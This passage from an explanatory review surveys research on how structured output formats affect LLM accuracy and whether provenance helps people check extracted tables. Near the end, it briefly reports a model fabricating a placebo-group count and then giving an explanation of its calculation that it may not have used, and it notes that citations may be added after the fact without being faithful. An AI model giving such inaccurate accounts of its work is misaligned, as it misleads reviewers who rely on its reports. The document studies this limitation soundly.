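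For the open-weight models, the difference between structured output and free text was statistically significant in 76 of 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method. Structured output did worse in 72 of those 76. Chance alone would produce only about seven significant results. The losses were most common in maths, while most of the differences on science questions were not statistically significant.

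Most of the drop in accuracy came from asking for a format in the prompt. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy.

Lee and colleagues think the format changes how much reasoning the model writes down. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Right answers became wrong most often when the structured version was much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, and question difficulty could affect both length and accuracy.

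Newer commercial models showed little or no drop in score when the prompt only asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. In one case, enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's maths score by 59 points. The model often wrote a placeholder about solving the problem instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training with JSON didn't carry over to other formats.

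Having the model reason first and format afterward recovered most of the loss. One method used two calls, the first to answer in free text and the second to convert that answer to the required format. It significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. The other method let the model think privately before writing the formatted answer, which improved 43 and worsened 11. Private thinking had a larger average gain than two calls, 9.2 points against 6.8, but it worsened results more often.

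### How much capacity the model has to spare

In *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026), Fan argues that newer models avoid the tax only when the task is easy enough for them, and that a demanding format would still hurt the performance of a model close to the limit of what it can solve. The study also addresses a weakness of earlier comparisons, in which the JSON prompts often required more work than the prose prompts.

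Fan compared three prompts on 100 hard competition maths problems. The first just asked the model to think step by step. The second asked for a detailed analysis in prose, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The third asked for the same analysis in a large JSON schema.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
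| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Detailed instructions account for about 8 points of the loss for the two weaker models. The JSON format accounts for a further loss of 28 points for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini.

Haiku's score fell mostly because its responses hit the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON responses were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its step-by-step score. GPT-4o-mini hadn't run out of tokens, and a higher limit barely helped it. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity. The results fit that explanation, but Fan couldn't observe this competition inside the models.

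This largely explains why the two studies seem to disagree about Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found no loss with a schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and Fan found none with a similarly small schema. Haiku scored 90.3% with a single reasoning field, 86.0% with a medium schema, and 55.3% with the large one, again under the lower token limit.

A small schema can still lower scores if it leaves the model no room to reason. When Fan's schema asked only for the answer, GPT-4o scored 17%, compared with 56% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it stopped writing out its reasoning.

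It is much less certain that formatting requirements make the strongest models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from a maths competition, a net loss of seven correct answers, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.092). The finding that Sonnet was unaffected is also in doubt. It originally scored 93% in the test of schema sizes, but two later runs with the large schema gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, although the same model's scores on the other schemas stayed stable.

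Fan didn't test strict constrained decoding, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that enforcement adds little harm. Its results also support having models reason before they write structured output. When the models reasoned in prose and then wrote the JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%.

### Comparing the same prompt with and without constraints

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues defended constrained decoding on a narrower question. They tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without enforcing the output format, and kept the prompt and expected format the same. The tasks included school maths, competition maths and joining the last letters of names.

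They distinguish a format constraint, which enforces only the structure, from a validity constraint, which also uses something known about the answer. On the last-letter task, for example, a validity constraint requires exactly four letters for four names.

Enforcing the format had no effect on models that already followed it. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% on the last-letter task with or without the constraint. Gemma 2 9B improved from 0% to 35.8%, but this exaggerates the benefit because the scoring rejected JSON inside Markdown code markers, which models often add and software can easily remove.

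Validity constraints helped more, adding up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday" as its answer. A constraint limiting the answer to four letters changed this to "aady". The same mistake could happen when a model copies a figure from its reasoning into a table. But such a constraint only helps if the model already has the right information. If it had picked the wrong name, the answer would still have four letters and look just as valid.

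Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that the choice of format matters more than enforcing it. But Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from enforcement in matched comparisons, while Lee and colleagues found a small average loss and the collapse of GPT-5.4-nano. The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because it assumes that the reasoning stays the same. When the reasoning is inside the JSON or XML, the decoder can change it. For example, the XML rules that Lee and colleagues print ban less-than and greater-than signs from the reasoning, although a maths solution may need them.

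In the October tests, many models also still did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in ordinary text first. With constraints in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2% on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71% when it reasoned in text first. Qwen3.5-27B, the newest and largest model in that comparison, scored 93.3% inside JSON and 95.7% with text first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

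### Designing an extraction pipeline

These reasoning tests used maths, science and logic puzzles, so their percentages don't apply to long documents. Extracting Cedar's bond from a note takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, and Lee and colleagues expect formatting to harm simple extraction less. Questions that require converting units, choosing between conflicting figures or interpreting a definition are probably closer to the tests.

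The little direct evidence from extraction points to small effects. *LitXBench* (2026) had six models extract experiments from scientific papers, either as JSON or as program code. JSON scored between 0.04 lower and 0.02 higher than code on a 0-to-1 scale, though it took more attempts. Both formats are structured, so this isn't a comparison with plain prose. Singh and colleagues likewise found that enforcing a schema hardly changed the accuracy of the values.

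A small, flat schema is the safest choice, especially for a small model. It keeps the output short, makes the provider less likely to reject the schema, and leaves more room for reasoning. It doesn't have to reduce accuracy either, since SLIDERS did about as well on Loong with an average of 3.3 fields as with 13.3.

The model should also reason before it fills in the fields. LiteCoST writes a reasoning trace before the final table. If everything has to be in one JSON record, the quotation and explanation should come before the value so that the model can use them when it writes the value. This advice matters less for models that reason privately before answering, since they already separate the two steps. Converting free text in a second call can introduce copying errors, such as a dropped digit.

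When an application needs hundreds of fields, separate calls can keep each output manageable. The 369-field schema could be split into ten schemas of about 37 fields each, and a format error would then mean repeating only one call. But the financial reports averaged about 140,000 input tokens, so reading a whole report ten times would take about 1.4 million. Splitting the document as well would avoid most of the repeated reading, but the system would then have to reconcile the separate records.

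## Are structured answers easier to check?

A record can satisfy its schema and still contain wrong values, so a program or a person has to check it against the source. If the record includes where each value came from, programs can catch many errors with little effort, but they rarely detect what the model left out. People check faster when a claim links to the exact place that supports it, but the experiments so far don't show that people also find more errors. None of these experiments compares a table with the same facts in prose.

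### What a program can check

Suppose the model returns this row for Cedar Freight, with a quotation for each amount:

| Company | Bank loans (€m) | Quotation, p. 93 | Bonds (€m) | Quotation, p. 131 | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Freight | 310 | "bank loans of €310 million" | 145 | "senior notes due 2031 of €145 million" | 455 |

The row is correct and passes every check below. For each check, the next table shows two altered versions of the row, one with an error the check catches and one with an error it misses.

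| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quotation in the report | An invented quotation about a bond | A real quotation about a bond that Cedar owns as an investment |
| Find the value in the quotation | 130 in the cell, 310 in the quotation | 290 in both, from a sentence about last year's loans |
| Test the type, unit and range | "about 310", or 310,000,000 in a column of millions | 130 |
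| Recalculate the total | A total of 465 | A missing bond, which leaves a total of 310 that adds up |
| Rerun the query | A final answer of €545 million | A wrong value that the query reads correctly from the table |

When the program matches quotations to the source, it should ignore differences in punctuation and spacing. Joshi and colleagues print the quotation behind BioLargo's balance sheet figure with "$1740" where the report has "$1,740", so an exact match would reject a genuine quotation. The program also needs a rule for quotations that it can't find. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that drops them. This removes invented evidence, but it could also leave out a fact because its quotation was badly copied.

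Searching for the number alone doesn't work well, because the same number can occur in many places. In Cedar's report, for example, 310 could also be a count of trucks. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of basketball games, where many statistics have the same value. A simple program that searched the summary for each statistic's value and linked every match to that statistic got only 35–46% of its links right. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named the statistic as they wrote, more than 99% of the links were right.

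A real quotation that doesn't support the extracted value is harder to catch. Joshi and colleagues list confusion between fiscal and calendar years as a common error in SLIDERS. If a company's fiscal year 2024 ended in January 2024, its report would contain the quotation and the revenue figure exactly as extracted, but most of that revenue would belong to calendar year 2023. A reader would have to know which kind of year the question means to notice the mistake.

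Omissions are the main weakness of all these checks, because a missing record has no quotation to match and no value to test. A program can detect that Cedar's row is missing if it is set to expect three companies, but it usually has no expected number of debts for each company. Omissions are also common. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, a study of extraction from medical research, reports that all the models it tested in 2025 were precise but left out key information. Customised prompts raised the share of key information the models found by up to 15%.

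Comparing a table with totals printed in the source can reveal some omissions. If Cedar's balance sheet gave total borrowings of €455 million, a table listing only the bank loans would fall €145 million short.

### Comparing claims as triples

A program can also split an answer into triples and test each one against the source, usually with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one piece of text supports another. The test would flag a false triple, such as (Birch Tools, issued, 2031 bond), separately from the correct ones.

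*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) compared several versions of this method on 1,600 summaries of news articles that people had rated for consistency with the source. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries accepted and the share of inconsistent ones rejected. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the program compares | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole summary with the article | 66.0% |
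| Triples from the summary with the article (GraphEval) | 71.5% |
| Triples from the summary with triples from the article (GraphEval+) | 53.0% |
| Single sentences | 67.0% |
| Sentences with one neighbour on each side | 70.0% |

The top two scores come from the original GraphEval paper, and the others are from Agrawal's own tests. Triples helped a little when the program compared them with the article's text, but the score fell almost to chance when it turned the article into triples as well. This is partly because GraphEval+ counts a summary as a hallucination if the model fails to extract triples from it. The source triples may also lower the score by leaving out details such as dates and conditions.

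Plain sentences with a little context did nearly as well as GraphEval and took about 30 minutes to process, compared with eight hours for GraphEval+. This is weak support for using a graph to check answers, and the articles averaged only 359 tokens. In a 200-page report, the program would first have to find the right passage for each triple. It would still miss omissions, since every claim in an incomplete answer can be true.

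### Links to a data table

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether links to structured data help people check a text. In their method, the model writes the name of a field wherever a value belongs, and a program fills in the value. For the debt question, the model would write `cedar.total` and the program would replace it with 455. A reader can then hover over the number to see which cell it came from. The model can't miscopy a digit, but it can still name the wrong field.

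Sixty people recruited online checked summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. GPT-4 wrote the summaries. The researchers confirmed that these were correct, then made faulty versions by replacing one number with another statistic that differed by no more than two. Each person checked four summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a reward for correct answers.

With the links, people took 20% less time on average, rated the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at telling whether a summary contained an error. This is surprising, since hovering over an altered number should have shown them that it came from the wrong statistic.

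The test assumed that the table was correct. In a system like SLIDERS, a model also fills in the table, so a reader who follows a link to a cell still has to compare that cell with the report. The links also cover only the values, not the words around them. A sentence saying that Cedar's debt "fell to €455 million" could link to the correct figure even if the debt had risen to that amount.

Requiring field names can also make answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary text but only 21 when it had to use field names. GPT-4 dropped from 30 to 28. Both models are long obsolete, but small models might still have this problem.

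### Shorter quotations

In an experiment without tables, Slobodkin and colleagues had a Gemini model from 2023 select relevant passages, then write each sentence from the passages assigned to that sentence. They compared this with a method that cites whole documents, on summarising several documents and answering questions in a few sentences. People then judged whether the citation for each sentence fully supported it.

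| Task | Measure | Whole documents cited | Short passages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Time to check a text | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Summaries | Sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answers | Time to check a text | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Answers | Sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Citing short passages reduced checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers, probably because people had much less to read. For the answers, the average citation shrank from 2,153 tokens to 48. Savings might be larger with annual reports, where a reader given a citation to the whole document would have 200 pages to search.

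A short quotation can leave out something the reader needs, which helps explain why support fell for the summaries. The cited passages partly supported 42% of the 109 sentences that lacked full support, and the missing support was often elsewhere in the same source sentence or in the next one. A good display would therefore show the quotation with some of the surrounding text.

Each method produced its own texts, so differences between the texts could explain some of the difference in time. The experiment also measured how quickly people could judge a citation, not how many planted errors they found.

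### Checking a table that a model has filled in

Researchers who write systematic reviews have tested a task much closer to checking a table of company debts. They copy details from many studies into a standard table, and a second person often checks the work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared having Claude extract the data and a person check it with having people do all the work. The comparison used six reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

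The results with AI were slightly better, with 91.0% of items correct against 89.0% for people alone. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, affected 2.5% and 2.7% of items. Using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides on the same trial, breaks the errors down by type:

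| Type of error | AI with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Missed data was the largest problem with both methods. After the human check, 99.2% of the values the AI method returned were correct, but it had correctly extracted only 89.4% of the data available in the studies. Reviewers would probably gain more by searching for missing data than by rechecking the filled cells. Quotations make it easier to forget to search for missing data, because they direct reviewers to what the model found.

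Some fabricated values also survived the check, even though someone was supposed to compare the extracted data with the study. The rate was low, but higher than for people working alone. This is consistent with older evidence that checking removes only some errors. Gartlehner cites error rates of 34–36% when one person extracts data, 16–24% when a second person verifies it, and 14–16% when two people extract it independently.

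The trial has several limits. It used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all out of date. The researchers had trouble tracking time consistently, and a chart in the slides appears to show that the AI method was slower in one of the six reviews, taking 85 minutes per study against 60 for the other method. The adjudicators went back to the publications when the two methods disagreed, so an error that both made could easily count as correct. Both methods also involved filling in the same kind of table, so the trial doesn't show that a table makes it easier for a person and a model to share the work, only that they can share it.

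*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on clinical trial plans, which can run to more than 100 pages. Thirteen trial coordinators each completed two spreadsheets, one blank and one that GPT-4o-mini had mostly filled in. They reported finishing the pre-filled one at least 40% faster and finding it less demanding. The coordinators estimated the times themselves, and the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

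The pre-filled spreadsheets needed many corrections. The system scored 69.6% on average against the reference data, and only 46.2% on the requirements for trial sites. Babaeipour and colleagues describe the assisted work as more accurate as well as faster. The experiment had too few participants to show much about which mistakes they tend to miss.

Other evidence is more limited. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a test in which only two people corrected AI extractions for some studies and worked by hand on others. A 2026 conference abstract, *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, found consistent time savings across earlier studies, but accuracy was only 37.0–66.7% on some regulatory and clinical trial tasks. In one of those studies, the time per article fell from about 240 minutes to 4.5,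 which leaves little time to check the results carefully.

Companies that sell these tools say provenance solves the problem. Elicit, whose product extracts data from research papers, argues that checking won't use up the time saved because each value is one click from its source. It also reports a 1.0% hallucination rate over 5,100 data points, equal to that of experienced reviewers. This rate doesn't measure how many values the system missed.

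*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned trial of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that has no results yet. The study will compare the two methods on 100 medical trials and test whether the model can find and correct its own errors. As in the earlier trial, the adjudicator will review only items on which the two methods disagree, so errors that both make will not be counted.

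*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, allows AI to propose values and supporting snippets but requires people to verify any number that affects a review's results. It treats descriptive details, such as the country where a study took place, as less risky. Reviewers should also record which fields AI filled in and which ones someone confirmed against the source. A similar column in the debt table would show an analyst whether anyone had checked page 131.

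### The SLIDERS audit

When SLIDERS disagreed with a reference answer, the quotations it kept as provenance helped Joshi and colleagues find out whether the system or the reference was at fault. They found both kinds of error. Some reference answers in Loong had missing units or wrong values. FinanceBench assumes that each answer is on a single page, but for two questions the team found a more complete answer spread over several pages.

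This is good evidence that provenance helps experts diagnose mistakes. Without its quotations, the system's answer on BioLargo would simply have looked wrong.

The audit is less useful as a measure of accuracy because it covered only cases where SLIDERS and the reference disagreed. It would have missed any mistake they shared. Reviewing only answers that were marked wrong also tends to produce corrections in the system's favour.

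The separate check that found 99% of 410 facts correct is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues mention it while discussing quotations that point to the wrong text, so it isn't entirely clear whether they counted correct values, correct quotations or both.

Joshi and colleagues also used SLIDERS to create the reference answers for the two largest test sets. They ran the system on the documents, checked the extracted values by hand, merged the records and wrote the queries themselves. Their checks corrected wrong values, but a debt that SLIDERS missed could also be missing from the reference answers unless someone noticed it. The system's scores on those tests may therefore be too high.

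Joshi and colleagues don't consider SLIDERS reliable enough to run unattended on the company filings. They recommend that a person use the quotations to correct each company's table, and say this is much faster than building the table from scratch. The experiments on links and quotations make that likely, but Joshi and colleagues give no timings of their own. Correcting the tables would be most useful when people plan to ask many questions, since they could correct the database once and reuse it.

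### Does the evidence show how the model reached its answer?

A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model used that passage to reach the claim. A model might generate the €145 million figure for Cedar's bond from its training data and then search for a page to cite. Page 131 would support the figure, so citing it would be correct but not faithful.

An analyst who only wants to know whether Cedar has the bond can use the citation to page 131 even if the model didn't rely on that page. Faithfulness matters more for predicting the model's later answers. If the model didn't rely on page 131, it might give the same figure for a newer report in which the bond had been repaid.

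Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested a method that adds links after the model has written an answer. The model first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with field names. The 60 people in their experiment checked summaries produced this way and were still faster with the links. Links can therefore help readers even when the model adds them after writing the text.

Choosing the evidence before writing should make citations more faithful, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. In the system by Slobodkin and colleagues, the model still had access to the text around its chosen passages as it wrote. Many of the details that the chosen passages didn't support were in that nearby text, which suggests that the model used more of the source than it cited.

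A model's explanation also doesn't prove how it reached its answer. In an example from Gartlehner, Claude reported that 17 women, or 40.5% of the group, had received a placebo, although the study listed only the men. When asked how it got the number, Claude said it had subtracted the men from the total. A reader can confirm the subtraction, but Claude gave the explanation afterwards and may not have calculated the number that way. The rationales in SLIDERS have the same limit.

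A SQL query is a faithful record of how a result was calculated, because the database runs it. If a query adds 310 and 145, the analyst knows how the database got 455. SLIDERS also uses SQL to merge and delete rows, so anyone with the log can see exactly what changed. However, the log doesn't show why the model deleted a row, and the model could still misreport the query's result in the final answer.

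### Do tidy fields invite too much trust?

Critics worry that people will trust a number in a table more than the same number in a paragraph that expresses uncertainty. A table cell can't show uncertainty unless the schema provides a place for it, which is why GPT-5.5's guesses about customers in the PhantomFill experiment looked like facts.

None of the studies here directly tests whether structured answers are easier to check, but the experiment with basketball summaries is relevant. People felt 5% more confident when the summaries had links to the data table, although they found no more errors. They had the table either way, so the small increase came from the links. Provenance links might therefore cause some of the misplaced trust they are supposed to prevent.

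Colours and scores could make this worse. Agrawal built a display that colours claims green, orange or red by how well they seem to match the source. Reviewers gave encouraging early feedback, but there was no controlled test with users. The GraphEval+ method developed for the same project scored only 53%, so people could easily trust a false claim that a method like that had labelled green.

### Provenance or tabular form?

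Provenance seems to help human readers check answers, with or without a table. Adding links saved time in the basketball experiment, where everyone had a table, and more precise citations saved time in the experiment with short quotations, where nobody did. Neither experiment compared readers with and without a table while keeping the provenance the same, so a table might also help.

Structured answers are probably easier to check when they cover many items. An analyst can look down a column of 100 companies and spot the blank cells or the one amount that is a thousand times too large. Finding the same problems in 100 paragraphs would take longer. Walia compared JSON rows with prose summaries but counted the errors a system made, not how many of them people caught, so the comparison doesn't settle this question.

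Structure matters more when a program checks the answer. A program can match quotations in prose, but it needs named fields and consistent units to recalculate totals, list blank cells and rerun queries. Those checks would also work on a table without source references, but they wouldn't show whether the values came from the report.

A direct test would give people the same answer as a table or a paragraph, with or without quotations. Researchers would plant the same wrong values and omissions in all four versions, then record how many of these errors people found, how long they took and how confident they were. The omissions would be especially important because current studies mostly measure how well people check what an answer includes.
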